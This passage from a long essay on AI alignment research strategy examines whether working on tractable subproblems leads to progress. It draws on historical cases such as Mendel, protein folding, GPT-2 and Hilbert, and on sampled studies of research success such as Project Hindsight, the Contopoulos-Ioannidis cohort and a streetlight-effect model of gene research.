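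Some of Mendel's words support Olby. Pea hybrids have varied offspring, but Mendel believed that some other hybrids breed true. *The Full Breadth of Mendel's Genetics* quotes his remark that this mattered especially for the history of evolution, since such hybrids "acquire the status of *new species*" (Mendel's emphasis).

Several biologists have defended the older view. Ellis and van Dijk (2023), in *Mendel's terminology and notation reveal his understanding of genetics*, quote Mendel's aim of finding a "generally applicable law governing the formation and development of hybrids" and restate it, "to put this simply", as a quantitative theory of inheritance. That restatement is the step in dispute, since a law for hybrids becomes a theory of inheritance only if one assumes that hybrids follow the same rules as everything else.

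There are better grounds for their conclusion. A Brünn newspaper reported in March 1865 that Mendel had lectured on fertilisation and seed production "in general and in the case of hybrids in particular", and knowledge of later genetics could not have influenced the reporter. Mendel also thought that plants could not differ fundamentally in important respects, because organic life developed on a single plan. Ellis and van Dijk explain that his symbols describe a plant by its potential offspring, so one letter is enough for a plant that breeds true. *Mendel's controlled pollination experiments in Mirabilis jalapa confirmed his discovery* points out that Mendel also wrote *A*/*A* and *a*/*a* for the union of two like elements.

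Little other evidence survives to settle the matter. Van Dijk, Weissing and Ellis (2018), in *How Mendel's Interest in Inheritance Grew out of Plant Improvement*, trace his interest to a third source, the practical breeding of better plants, but note that somebody burned his notebooks after his death. From what survives, Mendel seems to have been answering the hybridisers' question, as Olby argues, while expecting the answer to have wider implications, as Olby's critics argue.

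Whether Mendel belongs on a defender's list depends on what his target was. He made his problem tractable by choosing a plant whose offspring he could count and varieties he had tested. If the target was a law for all hybrids, he found about half of it. When he later crossed hawkweeds, the hybrids bred true, and he never learned why. Botanists found in the early 1900s that hawkweeds mostly make seed without fertilisation. If the target is taken to be founding genetics, his peas are a very poor example of choosing a subproblem well, because nobody in 1856 was trying to do that.

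### Two meanings of "the folding problem"

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. In the 1960s Christian Anfinsen and colleagues showed that an unfolded enzyme could refold by itself in a test tube. Anfinsen wrote in 1973 that the final shape is "determined by the totality of interatomic interactions and hence by the amino acid sequence". This gave researchers hope of calculating the shape from the sequence. The refolding result also raised a puzzle, which Cyrus Levinthal described in 1969. A chain has too many possible shapes to find the right one by trying them at random, yet real proteins often fold in a fraction of a second.

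People called all of this "the protein folding problem". In a 2008 review with that title, Ken Dill and colleagues divided it into three puzzles, which were what the folding code is, how a chain folds, and whether anyone can predict the shape from the sequence. Prediction was the easiest to score. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of the CASP contest had given teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes were not yet public, then compared the predictions with the measured shapes.

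In November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of most proteins in the CASP contest about as accurately as experiments could measure them. DeepMind announced it as "a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology", and John Moult, a co-founder of the contest, told *Nature* that "in some sense the problem is solved". In its scientific paper the following year, DeepMind more precisely described prediction as one component of the protein folding problem. But the short label spread, and in April 2022 a commenter on an essay by Ngo listed "protein folding", along with Go and chess, among things AI could already do at a human or superhuman level.

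AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 known structures and from comparisons between related sequences. It predicts a protein's final shape but not how the chain folds into it, so it did little to explain the mechanism of folding. The Nobel committee used the narrower description in 2024, when it honoured Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind "for protein structure prediction".

This is a mild case that favors defenders. Prediction was on the list in 2008, and Anfinsen had already discussed it in 1973, so nobody invented the target afterwards. A biologist who wanted to know the shape of an enzyme got what she wanted. A physicist who thought the folding code was the central difficulty could say either that it is still unsolved or that prediction never required solving it. Which is correct depends on what the physicist wanted the code for.

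### What GPT-2 looked like in 2019

For decades language models were components of other systems, such as speech recognisers, where engineers used them to estimate which of two similar-sounding sentences someone was more likely to have said. In 1969 the linguist Noam Chomsky wrote that the notion of the probability of a sentence was "an entirely useless one". Fifty years later OpenAI released GPT-2, which also only predicted the next piece of a text. The best-known sample of its writing was a news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes.

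In a comment under Wentworth's essay on the state of the field, Leo Gao, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI, wrote that many academics disliked GPT-2. An early paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as they get larger, went almost unnoticed, and even the GPT-3 paper attracted little attention at first. Gao says it was "genuinely unclear" whether GPT-2's unicorn story was a first step towards general AI or a forgettable amusement. Older researchers in language and vision kept saying that neural networks learned syntax without meaning and had made no progress on real intelligence. Gao thinks this view was reasonable but turned out to be wrong, because progress on a hard problem often doesn't look like an attempt to solve it.

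Gao was recalling events from several years earlier to support an argument, but hindsight bias would have pushed his memory in the opposite direction. OpenAI's GPT-2 paper also fits his account. Its abstract describes the results as "a promising path" towards systems that learn language tasks from examples in ordinary text, but the paper calls the model's unaided performance "still far from use-able".

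People who cite this case often leave out Gao's concession that, by his estimate, at least 90% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, contribute nothing towards general AI. He says this was already true when the companies still published their important work. A researcher who picked a tractable subproblem in machine learning in 2015 would very probably have picked one that led to such a paper.

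Wentworth accepted "to some extent" that progress can be indirect, but said that people can often tell when work is not progress of any kind. His criterion is whether the work is general enough to stay relevant once somebody solves the rest of the problem, which may change several things unpredictably. Gao replied that the equivalent question for language models was whether they would scale, and that nobody knew in the days of GPT-2. He said interpretability is in the same position now and might turn out to be either the thing that works or a dead end.

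Wentworth largely agreed about interpretability. He wrote that the field would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as much time as there seems to be. But he didn't usually count it as "prosaic alignment", his term for the mainstream work he considers streetlighting, because its culture and mindset are different. He thought the four other kinds of work Gao then proposed, such as building small models that deceive on purpose, were basically useless in practice.

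### Critics relabel too

Wentworth may well be right about the culture of interpretability, and he said so before anyone knew whether it would succeed. But if the most promising tractable work doesn't count as prosaic, the claim that prosaic work makes no progress becomes harder to refute, because any future success could be exempted too. Sceptics of neural networks can avoid refutation in a similar way. Another commenter told Gao that many linguists had not changed their minds, and cited a recent paper that treats what language models do as mere engineering, separate from understanding. Critics of this kind stop calling a problem the real one once somebody has solved it.

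Wentworth went further in the comments on *So you want to make marginal progress* (2025), where a commenter gave deep learning as a counterexample to the claim that research always depends on a big central problem. Wentworth replied that the claim is "basically-always true", but that in some fields, including deep learning today, people have already solved the big central problems, so only small pieces of progress remain. He added that any problem a paradigm cannot solve is a big central one, and that progress on the paradigm's smaller subproblems is unlikely to carry over to whatever does solve it.

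It is hard to disprove the claim that a field advances by small steps when, and only when, its central problem has been solved. If small steps are working, a defender can say the central problem has already been solved, and if they aren't, that it is still open. Neither result is evidence unless we can tell whether the central problem has been solved without looking at whether small steps are working.

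One way to test the claim is to ask what the central problem of deep learning was and when someone solved it. If the answer is 2012, when a large neural network won an image recognition contest by a wide margin, then many experts failed to notice for years, as Gao's account of GPT-2 suggests. In that case, alignment researchers might also fail to notice when their central problem is solved, and the distinction gives them little help in choosing what to do. If the answer is the transformer in 2017, then five years of rapid progress on images and translation came before the solution. Much of that progress carried over, since the transformer kept the attention mechanism and the usual way of training networks.

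Kuhn's example from chemistry is mixed evidence on whether earlier results remain usable under a new paradigm. Before Dalton, chemists recorded that the two oxides of carbon contained 56% and 72% oxygen by weight. After Dalton, they wrote that one weight of carbon combines with either 1.3 or 2.6 weights of oxygen, which made the ratio of two to one obvious. They could use these old measurements at once, but others did not fit the theory. Joseph Proust, a fine experimenter, had found a ratio of 1.47 to 1 for the oxides of copper where the theory required 2 to 1, and chemists took almost another generation to bring such figures into line. Kuhn thought that scientists working in a new paradigm usually keep much of the old vocabulary and apparatus but seldom use them in quite the old way.

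Wentworth also made a forecast, which is more useful. When the commenter said it was not obvious that a paradigm shift would invalidate current work in AI safety, Wentworth replied that it was "extremely obvious" that one would come before superintelligence. That forecast could be shown false only if someone says beforehand what would count as such a shift.

People can also suspect relabelling where there was none. Some critics of mainstream alignment work compare it to early aviation, in which other builders put an engine in a machine and crashed it because they could not steer, while the Wright brothers solved control first. A commenter under *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies* calls this story "very revisionist". But Wilbur Wright named control as the main remaining problem in September 1901, more than two years before the first powered flight. He told a meeting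 of engineers that people already more or less knew how to build wings and engines, and that once someone had worked out how to balance and steer the machine, "all other difficulties are of minor importance". He was partly wrong, since by the end of that year the brothers were back to testing wing shapes in a wind tunnel.

### Darwin finished, Turing unfinished

How a historian labels an idea can also depend on the stage at which they look at it. In *Intuitions about solving hard problems*, Ngo (2022) cited Einstein and Darwin in support of his rule that a breakthrough should strike people as the right type of idea, and Turing's machine against it. Shimi, in the comments, called this "a sort of weird double standard". Ngo judged Darwin and Einstein by their mature theories, but asked readers to imagine Turing's idea before Turing had proved anything interesting with it. Shimi predicted that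 going back far enough in any of the great cases would reveal a crucial step that did not look like the right type of idea.

Shimi also objected that some insights change the rules by which people judge them. On one reading, Galileo redefined rest and motion so that a moving earth no longer contradicted what people saw. His contemporaries could have seen this more as changing the question than as answering it.

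Ngo denied the double standard. He said that Darwin's and Einstein's big insights came months or years before their mature theories, or decades in Darwin's case. Shimi answered that this only made Darwin more like Turing, because the initial insight needed many additions before anyone could defend it.

The dates support Ngo. Einstein realised in 1907 that gravity and acceleration are equivalent and needed eight more years to complete general relativity. Darwin had the idea of natural selection by 1838. But Ngo's rule is about how listeners react to an idea, and the contemporary reactions fit it less well. The Linnean Society in London heard papers by Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace on natural selection in July 1858. The following May, the society's president, Thomas Bell, regretted that the year had not brought "any of those striking discoveries which at once revolutionize" a science. Thomas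 Huxley did write that his first thought on grasping Darwin's idea had been "How extremely stupid not to have thought of that!", but he published this nearly thirty years later.

Turing's machine was better received. Alonzo Church, who had his own rival definition of what can be computed, wrote in a 1937 review that Turing's definition had the advantage of making its match with the ordinary notion of a calculation "evident immediately". Church, one of the best-qualified readers of the time, therefore found Ngo's counterexample compelling, while Bell, the president of a scientific society, missed one of Ngo's best examples. Two reactions prove little, and Bell had heard only short extracts. But anyone applying Ngo's rule to alignment research should look for reactions like these, since a modern reader already knows which ideas were big.

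Ngo accepted part of the criticism. He said he would be happy if all his essay did was make people distinguish between "I have an insight that could plausibly solve the problem" and "I have little traction, but this is my best direction". Shimi agreed.

### Some problem or this problem

A commenter on Shimi's own essay for Conjecture raised a different objection. The commenter wrote that Shimi's examples mostly have the form "an idea that looked like garbage led to the solution of an important problem", whereas alignment needs an idea that someone produces while trying to solve *x*, after which *x* gets solved. The commenter expected different ways of working to succeed when the problem is chosen in advance than when any important result will do.

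This removes Microsoft from the list, because its founders could build whatever customers wanted after their first product and would have counted almost any large business as a success. It also removes computer science, which was an unplanned by-product. Copernicus stays, because he and the astronomers who followed him wanted to explain the motions of the planets.

Whether Taniyama's conjecture counts as a subproblem of Fermat's last theorem depends on the starting date. In the 1950s Taniyama was not trying to prove Fermat's theorem, so his conjecture is an example of research that proved useful for something else. But in 1986 Ken Ribet proved that the conjecture would imply Fermat's theorem, and Andrew Wiles then set to work on part of the conjecture in order to prove the theorem. From 1986 onwards it is exactly the sort of case the commenter asked for, with a fixed target and a subproblem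 that Ribet had shown would lead to it. Alignment has no result like Ribet's, so no researcher can show that solving their subproblem would lead to a solution of the whole problem.

### When relabelling is a discovery

People sometimes change their description of the problem because they have learned something. In 1905 physicists could explain the known experiments about equally well with Hendrik Lorentz's theory, which kept the ether, and with Einstein's, which didn't need it. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* points out that Einstein's theory proved far more fruitful over time. Physicists who had spent years asking how the ether behaves learned that they didn't need an answer. A historian who judged physics by its success with the ether would miss the most important thing that happened.

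On this view, finding out which subproblem matters is part of the research. Nobody in 2019 could have looked up how much a machine would learn by predicting text. The historian A. Rupert Hall argued more generally that historians of science cannot really follow Butterfield's advice. Later scientists know more than earlier ones did, and a historian who ignored this could hardly say which work was important.

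This seems to be the best defence of relabelling, and it is often correct. But if people discovered only along the way that a subproblem was the one that mattered, past successes don't support a researcher's claim that their own subproblem will turn out to be the important one.

One can still tell discovery from rewriting by comparing the result with a statement of the target that someone working on it wrote before the success. If the result meets the target as stated, there was no relabelling. If it does not, the new label is a discovery if the result showed people who still cared about the old target that it was impossible or rested on a mistake, or if it later helped somebody reach it. The new label is a rewriting if all one can tell those people is that the result was very important. In the 1920s, David Hilbert wanted a complete system for mathematics and a proof of its consistency. By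 his own standards, he would have had to accept that Gödel's theorems of 1931 were about his problem, but not that the computer was what he had been looking for.

| Case | Target, as someone stated it beforehand | What the work delivered | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | Balancing and steering in the air (Wilbur Wright, 1901) | An aeroplane that its pilot could control | No relabelling |
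| Protein folding | The code, the mechanism and prediction (Dill and colleagues, 2008) | Prediction | No relabelling of "prediction"; a rewriting if "folding" means all three |
| Mendel's peas | A general law for hybrids (Mendel, 1866) | A law for hybrids with varied offspring | Target partly met; "founding genetics" is a later label |
| GPT-2 and its successors | Systems that learn language tasks from ordinary text (OpenAI, 2019) | Such systems, and a route to much more general ones | Target met; the wider importance was a discovery |
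| Foundations of mathematics | A complete system with a proof of consistency (Hilbert, 1920s) | A proof that no such system is possible, and later the computer | The proof was a discovery about the target; the computer was a separate gain |

The test depends on people writing their targets down. Ngo proposed something close to this: anyone with a new alignment technique should state which part of it addresses the hard part of the problem, or else admit that the technique is only for worlds where the problem is fairly easy. He wanted to save newcomers time, but such statements would also make relabelling by either side easier to catch. In 2022, for instance, Soares named the sharp left turn as the hard core of the problem. If very capable systems arrive and keep behaving well, defenders could not simply say that their favourite method had been the real problem all along, and Soares could not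 say that he had meant something else.

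## What studies found when cases were sampled instead of picked

Hand-picked cases cannot give a success rate, even when their targets are on record. Estimating one requires choosing cases by a rule and reporting on all of them, including the unremarkable ones. A few groups have tried this, mostly in weapons research and medicine, where governments wanted to know which of their spending had been useful. The results depended heavily on the rule used. None of the groups compared subproblem programmes with direct attempts at the whole problem, so their studies don't test whether working on subproblems is more successful.

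### Working back from successes

Retrospective tracing starts from a known success and works backwards to the research that led to it. The best-known example is the US Department of Defense's *Project Hindsight* (1969). Teams of scientists and engineers compared 20 recent military systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a cargo aircraft and naval mines, with the older equipment they replaced. They then looked for the "events" behind each improvement, defining an event as a new idea together with the first work to test it. They described 710 events and classed 91% as technology and 9% as science.

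The first results came out in 1966 and caused controversy. The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, sponsored its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), usually called TRACES. It followed five innovations back to their origins: the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory) and matrix isolation (a way of studying unstable molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas). About 70% of the events it found were research with no practical mission.

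The same dispute arose in medicine. President Lyndon Johnson said in 1966 that a great deal of basic research had been done and that it was time "to zero in on the targets". Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, who thought it wrong to apply lessons from weapons to medicine, asked doctors to choose the ten most important advances in heart and lung medicine, then identified the papers essential to them. In 1976 they reported that 62% of the papers were basic research and that 41% had no clinical aim when written. Grant, Green and Mason (2003) tried to repeat the exercise for newborn intensive care in *From Bedside to Bench* and got a very different figure.

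| Study | Successes it started from | How far back it looked | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | 20 military systems | To 1945 | 9% of 710 events were science |
| TRACES | Five innovations | To the 1850s | About 70% of events were research with no practical mission |
| Comroe and Dripps | Ten advances in heart and lung medicine | No fixed period | 62% of 529 key papers were basic research |
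| Grant and colleagues | Five advances in newborn care | Four generations of citations, or 13 to 21 years | 2% to 21% of papers were basic research |

Much of the conflict between Hindsight and TRACES comes from the periods they covered. Hindsight excluded everything before 1945. By its own figures, science aimed at a known problem took a median of nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more, so undirected research from the late 1940s had barely had time to reach one when the study was done. In TRACES, research with no mission was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation, a period that Hindsight's cut-off tended to exclude. The Hindsight report says that undirected science had been of immense value over 50 years or more, and that uses of Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations in the 20 systems would far outnumber the 710 events.

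Looking further back doesn't settle the matter, though. Nearly every invention rests on older science, so a study that goes back far enough will find plenty of basic research, even if the basic research funded today will lead nowhere. Anyone who traces a success back to its subproblems must also choose a starting date, as Ngo and Shimi did with Einstein.

The studies also defined "basic" differently. Comroe and Dripps counted any research that tried to find the mechanism behind an effect, so a physiologist investigating why blood pressure rises in a particular disease was doing basic research. Their 62% consists of 37% with no clinical aim and 25% with one. Much of that second group would have been directed research under Project Hindsight's definition. Grant and colleagues counted a paper as basic if a standard classification listed its journal as basic.

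Grant and colleagues fell back on this crude method because they couldn't make the original one work. Comroe and Dripps had looked for the "essential bodies of knowledge" behind each advance, but Grant and colleagues could find no usable limit to what was essential. One advance they studied was giving steroids to women about to give birth early, which helps the baby's lungs mature. The main trial dates from 1972, but the treatment spread only after someone pooled the results of many trials in the 1990s. If the statistical theory of pooling trials was essential to the advance, the list of essential knowledge has no obvious end. But a strict definition gave every advance the same path, from laboratory to animals to people.

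They therefore took recent papers on each of five advances, collected the most cited 5% of the references in those papers, and repeated this until they had four generations of papers. In their summary, the share of basic research in the oldest generation was between 2% and 21%, but their table lists 23% for steroids. More than a third of all the papers were in journals with no classification, and the researchers warn against making much of the result.

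Speaking of Research's *In defense of “The Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science”* (2010) calls the gaps in Comroe and Dripps's account minor flaws and says it should be possible to fill them and repeat the study. This is a fair reply to complaints about missing details, such as how many specialists voted, but it doesn't address the problem with the word "essential", which Grant and colleagues found only when they tried to fill the gaps.

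Hindsight did better on this point. Two teams separately studied the same torpedo. One found almost 40% more events than the other, but its list included about 90% of the other team's events, and the two lists showed much the same funding sources and costs.

### What tracing can say about subproblems

Project Hindsight recorded when and why people did each piece of work, so it is more useful for judging work on subproblems than the quarrel over basic research would suggest. Each new weapon combined roughly 100 to 200 advances, most of which made little difference alone. *Project Hindsight*, Sherwin and Isenson's 1967 summary in *Science*, reported that only 10% of the innovations had existed when engineers designed the weapon's predecessor. These findings are close to Drexler's description of engineering.

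But the engineers often did not know which components they would need. About 41% of the events behind the Lance missile, and 60% of those behind Minuteman II, happened after development of the missile had begun. The department had gone ahead with at least three programmes because someone assured it that the necessary knowledge was already available, but the events show that it wasn't. More than 85% of the technological events came after a group working on an application had defined the problem. So defenders of tractable work can point out that people solved many small problems, and critics can point out that people often learned which ones mattered by trying to build the whole system.

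Hindsight also compared the share of events from universities, companies and government laboratories with the share of research money each had received, a comparison that lists of successes usually leave out. The shares agreed to within a few percentage points, and the report concluded that no type of organisation was markedly more efficient than the others. Research money served as a rough count of attempts, and once the teams accounted for it, the type of organisation with the most events no longer appeared to be ahead.

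The teams had no such count for failures. The report says that "only successes were studied" and that it had no control group. It then argues that, since other ways of managing research had not shown as high a rate of use, "it must be assumed that their efficacy was lower". That does not follow, because the teams never found out how many projects had used each approach. A style of management that was rare, or whose projects ended without a weapon, would look bad on this evidence even if it worked well.

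The report's excuse is that failures are extremely hard to define, and it gives a good example. The Navaho was a long-range missile that never entered service, yet teams studying other missiles, aircraft and submarines kept tracing engines, guidance systems and computers back to it. The report calls it a most prolific source of useful technology. Navaho failed to meet its own goal but was a great success judged by what other projects took from it. Anyone counting successes has to choose one of these standards before looking at the outcomes, or the count will favour whichever kind of work they already like.

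*Enhancing Army Science and Technology* (Chait, Lyons and colleagues, 2007) drew lessons from Project Hindsight Revisited, a new round of studies covering the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter, and the Stinger and Javelin missiles. All four had reached full-scale production, so the studies selected cases the same way the original Project Hindsight had four decades earlier.

Comroe and Dripps went further and built the selection into their definition of a key study, which excluded any study that had not yet served as a step towards one of the ten advances. An equally promising paper that led nowhere could not enter the sample. Their 62% is therefore the share of useful papers that were basic. It has the same flaw as Graham's line about great companies, because it doesn't measure how often basic papers proved useful.

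### A random sample of what survived

Choosing cases at random might correct this bias, and one philosopher tried it on scientific theories. Philosophers of science have long argued over lists much like those in the alignment dispute. In 1981 Larry Laudan listed theories, including phlogiston and the ether, that were successful in their day but that scientists later abandoned. Pessimists infer that today's successful theories will probably be abandoned too. Moti Mizrahi objected in *The Pessimistic Induction* (2013) that a hand-picked list cannot support a general claim about theories. He searched Oxford reference works for scientific theories and used random numbers to pick 40. Scientists still accepted about 72% of them, had abandoned about 15%, and disputed the other 12% or so.

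Random sampling kept Mizrahi from choosing the theories that suited him, but the dictionaries of physics and biology he sampled from over-represent theories that survived. People write such dictionaries mainly for readers who need current science, so an accepted theory is more likely to have an entry than one that nobody has used since 1850.

Excluding the disputed theories, the sample contains nearly five accepted theories for every abandoned one. By the formula for apparent success rates, if a reference work were three times as likely to include an accepted theory as an abandoned one, the true share of accepted theories would be about 62%. If it were 18 times as likely, the share would be about 21%, which would support the pessimists. The actual ratio can't be estimated from the sample.

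Even with a perfect list, the result would be weak evidence about tractable subproblems, because scientists can accept a theory that didn't do what its makers wanted. The theorems that came out of the vortex atom programme are still true, for example, but the programme didn't explain what atoms are.

### Following promises forward

Grant and colleagues ended by suggesting a study that would start from early research and follow it towards the clinic. Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis published a study of this kind the same year, *Translation of Highly Promising Basic Science Research into Clinical Applications* (2003). They searched the 1979 to 1983 issues of six leading basic science journals and took all 101 papers that clearly stated that the technology they studied held new promise for treating or preventing disease. They then checked what had become of each promise by October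 2002.

This is a forward cohort, a set of cases fixed at their start and followed to see how they turned out. The researchers assembled it about twenty years later, but they chose papers by what the authors had written at the time, not by what happened afterwards. Papers that led to nothing therefore stay in the count, and the authors' hopes are taken from print instead of memory, which also leaves little room for relabelling.

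Of the 101 promises, 27 had led to at least one published randomised trial, and 19 of those had at least one trial with a favourable result. Five had led to a licensed treatment, and doctors used only one of these extensively for its licensed purpose.

Someone who traced that one treatment backwards would have found a promising paper in a leading journal early in its history, and might have concluded that promising papers lead to treatments. Counting forward from all 101 papers gives about a 1% chance of extensive use. These figures are rough because there were so few successes. If the papers are a fair sample of such promises, the true rate could be from about 2% to 11% for licensed use and as high as 5% for extensive use.

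Whether five in 101 is a bad result depends on what one expected. Five licensed treatments could satisfy someone who favors trying many things, but any one promise, even in one of the best journals, was very unlikely to lead to a licensed treatment. The cohort is mainly a reason not to be confident in any particular line of work, even one's own, since every author in the sample had seen a use for the result.

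The six leading journals presumably published better work than most, which should raise the success rate. But the selection rule also excluded useful papers whose authors made no promises. The steroid treatment for premature babies, for example, goes back to a 1969 study by Graham Liggins of what sets off labour in sheep. Lambs born early after hormone treatment had well-aerated lungs, while many of the untreated ones died because they could not breathe properly. Grant and colleagues say that nobody could have predicted at the time how successful this would become. A sample limited to papers that made promises will miss such discoveries, which is appropriate if the question is whether people reach the targets they set themselves.

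Twenty years may also be too short a follow-up, since the sheep study's finding took about thirty to reach routine care. But Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues found that a technology with no published human study after 10 to 12 years was unlikely to get one later, so a longer follow-up would probably not have changed the total much.

The success rate of single findings also can't stand in for the success rate of a field, because a field can reach its goal even when nearly all of its papers fail. HIV research is an example. John Ioannidis, one of the researchers behind the cohort, recalls in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (2006) that 25 trials had reported significant effects on survival before any truly potent treatment existed. Several of those benefits no longer look credible, yet the field eventually found drugs that work. In addition, no one sorted the 101 papers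 by whether they dealt with the hard part of a disease or a convenient part.

The strongest predictor of progress was having an author who worked for a company. In those cases, the technology moved to human trials about eight times as fast, though the estimate is imprecise (between three and 19 times). Companies may push their findings harder, or they may get involved in findings that are already close to use. The cohort data can't distinguish these explanations, and only the first would be a reason to copy companies.

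Later counts have been similar. In 2024 Benjamin Ineichen and colleagues combined reviews covering 367 treatments tested in animals. About half went on to a study in people, 40% to a randomised trial, and 5% to regulatory approval. Because the sample came from published reviews, it leaves out treatments that nobody thought worth reviewing, which makes it more prone to selection bias than a cohort fixed at the start.

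An earlier survey of stroke research, described by Ioannidis, bears on whether researchers can predict which treatments will succeed. It covered 1,026 treatments that had been tried in animals with an induced stroke. The usual measure of success was how far a drug shrank the area of dead brain tissue. The drugs that went on to human testing had done no better on this measure than those that did not. So the field had a clear measure of progress on its subproblem but did not choose which drugs to test in people by it.

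### When a promising result narrows the search

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) offers an explanation for why a field keeps searching in a poor place, which a success rate doesn't explain. It argues that a fairly good early result can leave a whole field worse off than an early failure, even if no researcher is lazy, dishonest or unskilled.

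In the model, several researchers choose among several projects. Each project has a low, medium or high value, and nobody knows which until someone tries it. Everyone chooses twice, and after the first round everyone sees what the tried projects were worth, so they can switch to the best one in the second. Two people can use the same discovery without making it less valuable to either.

The paper gives a numerical example in which the effect appears, with five researchers and five projects. A project is worth 0 with probability 70%, 6 with probability 10%, and 15 with probability 20%. If nobody knows anything about the projects at the start, each researcher tries a different one. The chance that at least one project is worth 15 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Over the two rounds, each researcher earns 14.6 on average.

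Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one particular project is worth 6. A researcher who takes it twice earns 12. One who tries an unknown project first earns 3.6 on average in the first round (0.1 × 6 + 0.2 × 15). In the second round, this researcher has a 20% chance of earning 15 and otherwise goes back to the known 6, for an average of 7.8. The total is 11.4, so researchers who consider only their own results do better with the known project. All five take it and nobody finds a project worth 15, so the information, though true and useful, lowers the average from 14.6 to 12.

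The explorer bears the loss of searching for knowledge that others use. A single explorer would lose 0.6 on average, but each of the other four would gain 1.8 by copying any discovery in the second round. The effect goes away if great projects are so common that people look for them anyway, or so rare that looking is a waste even for the group.

The researchers tested this on 180 people in an online experiment run from Vienna. Groups of five looked for gems in five mountains, where 60% of mountains held a topaz, 20% a ruby and 20% a diamond. In some rounds the players knew nothing at the start, and in others they could see what one mountain held. Showing them a ruby cut the share of unknown mountains they explored by 38.6 percentage points. In rounds with at least one diamond, seeing a ruby made them 56% less likely to find a diamond. It lowered their total earnings by only about 5%, since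 a ruby is still valuable. Showing them a topaz made no significant difference.

For data on real research, the researchers used a database of papers published between 1980 and 2019 that link genes to diseases. Each link has a score for the strength of its evidence, and the researchers called the top 10% high-value, the next 30% medium-value and the rest low-value. They compared diseases whose best gene known by 2000 was medium-value with diseases for which scientists had found only low-value genes.

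In 1982 a study found a moderate link between a gene called *APOA1* and Tangier disease, which leaves people with almost no "good" cholesterol. Later research concentrated on that gene, but the cause is a different one, *ABCA1*, which scientists identified only in 1999. Early studies of Gardner syndrome, an inherited disease of the colon, found only weak links. Similar numbers of papers had been published on the two diseases, but scientists searched more widely for the cause of Gardner syndrome and had found it by 1991.

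Across the whole sample, diseases with an early medium-value gene were less likely to have a breakthrough, meaning a high-value gene, than diseases whose early efforts had failed. The abstract reports a difference of 16 percentage points and the introduction a delay of 2.8 years, but the main results section gives 11 points and 1.7 years. The direction of the effect is the same in both versions, but its size is evidently uncertain.

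### What mice have to do with it

A correlation like this could arise simply because diseases that yield a moderately good gene early are also diseases for which a great one is hard to find. To account for this, Hoelzemann and colleagues needed a factor that made an early medium-value find more likely but was unrelated to how hard the disease was, and they used mice for this purpose.

Many human genes have a close counterpart in the mouse, which makes them cheaper to study because scientists can experiment on the animal. These genes appeared in papers 2.6 years earlier than others and were about 27% more likely to have been studied before 2000. This is a clear example of the streetlight effect, in which researchers look where looking is easy. The value of these genes varies by disease. Of the 27 candidate genes for Tangier disease that have a mouse counterpart, seven were of medium value,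 compared with two of 23 for Gardner syndrome.

So scientists who start with the convenient genes are more likely to find a medium-value one early if they happen to work on a disease like Tangier. The researchers used the share of mouse genes that were medium-value to predict which diseases would have such an early find. A higher predicted chance of an early find was associated with fewer later breakthroughs, fewer new genes explored, and longer delays. Economists call a predictor used this way an instrumental variable.

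The method requires that the share of medium-value mouse genes affect breakthroughs only through the early find. This may not hold, because a larger share of medium-value genes may mean a smaller share of high-value ones, which would delay a breakthrough even if nobody had been distracted. The scores also seem to reflect evidence up to 2019. If so, the medium-value label depends partly on later findings, since a gene that looked moderately promising in 1990 and later proved to be the cause would now count as high-value.

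Two further checks make the distraction story more plausible. In the years after a medium-value find, the number of new genes that scientists explored for that disease, adjusted for the number of papers, fell by 24% relative to the average, with no sign of a decline beforehand. The delay also remained among diseases for which someone had found a high-value gene by 2019, so the fact that some diseases may have no such gene doesn't fully explain it.

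Competition weakened the effect. Among diseases with the fewest scientists, finding a medium-value gene early lowered the chance of a breakthrough by 17 percentage points, while among those with the most scientists it made no significant difference. The effect also disappeared in the experiment when only one player could profit from each mountain. This seems to conflict with Kwa's view that incentives such as the pressure to publish cause streetlighting. If latecomers get little credit for studying a popular gene, competition gives them a reason to look elsewhere. The effect of competition may depend on whether a field rewards people for being first or just for publishing something.

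Other research on tools that make some problems easier gives mixed results. Matt Clancy, who reviews studies of innovation, describes the effect of Phaser, a 2003 program that helped biologists work out the shape of a protein, but only if they already knew the shape of a similar one. Afterwards, protein families with at least one known structure gained about 7% more solved structures relative to other families. The extra structures seem to have been less important, as they more often went without a journal paper or a patent citation.

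Genetic maps of disease did better. Although the maps were unreliable, people found more with them than they would have without them. Clancy reports that about 85% of the links in one study failed to hold up later, and companies filed some patents on the false ones. But a true link raised patent applications by 0.5 to 0.7 a year, compared with 0.07 to 0.15 for a false one.

All of this concerns fields where there is something to find. Ioannidis also describes "null fields", which have no true discoveries to make, so the reported effects measure only the bias of the people reporting them. Research on candidate genes for depression was close to being one. Hoelzemann and colleagues assume that the early result is real and that everyone reads it correctly, so their model leaves out this worst case.

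The study's model also leaves out the critics' alternative, which is to attempt alignment head-on. Every project in the model takes the same resources to try and gives a clear answer after one attempt, whereas a head-on attempt at alignment might take twenty years and end without anyone being sure what it had shown. The study gives funders a reason to pay some people to avoid whatever already looks fairly promising, but people could follow that advice while all working on tractable subproblems, as long as they chose different ones.

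## How to build a fair reference class for alignment research

Grant archives already contain many of the records needed to compare subproblem programmes with head-on attempts. It is harder to decide which past programmes resemble alignment research closely enough for their success rate to tell us about its prospects.

### One case in many classes

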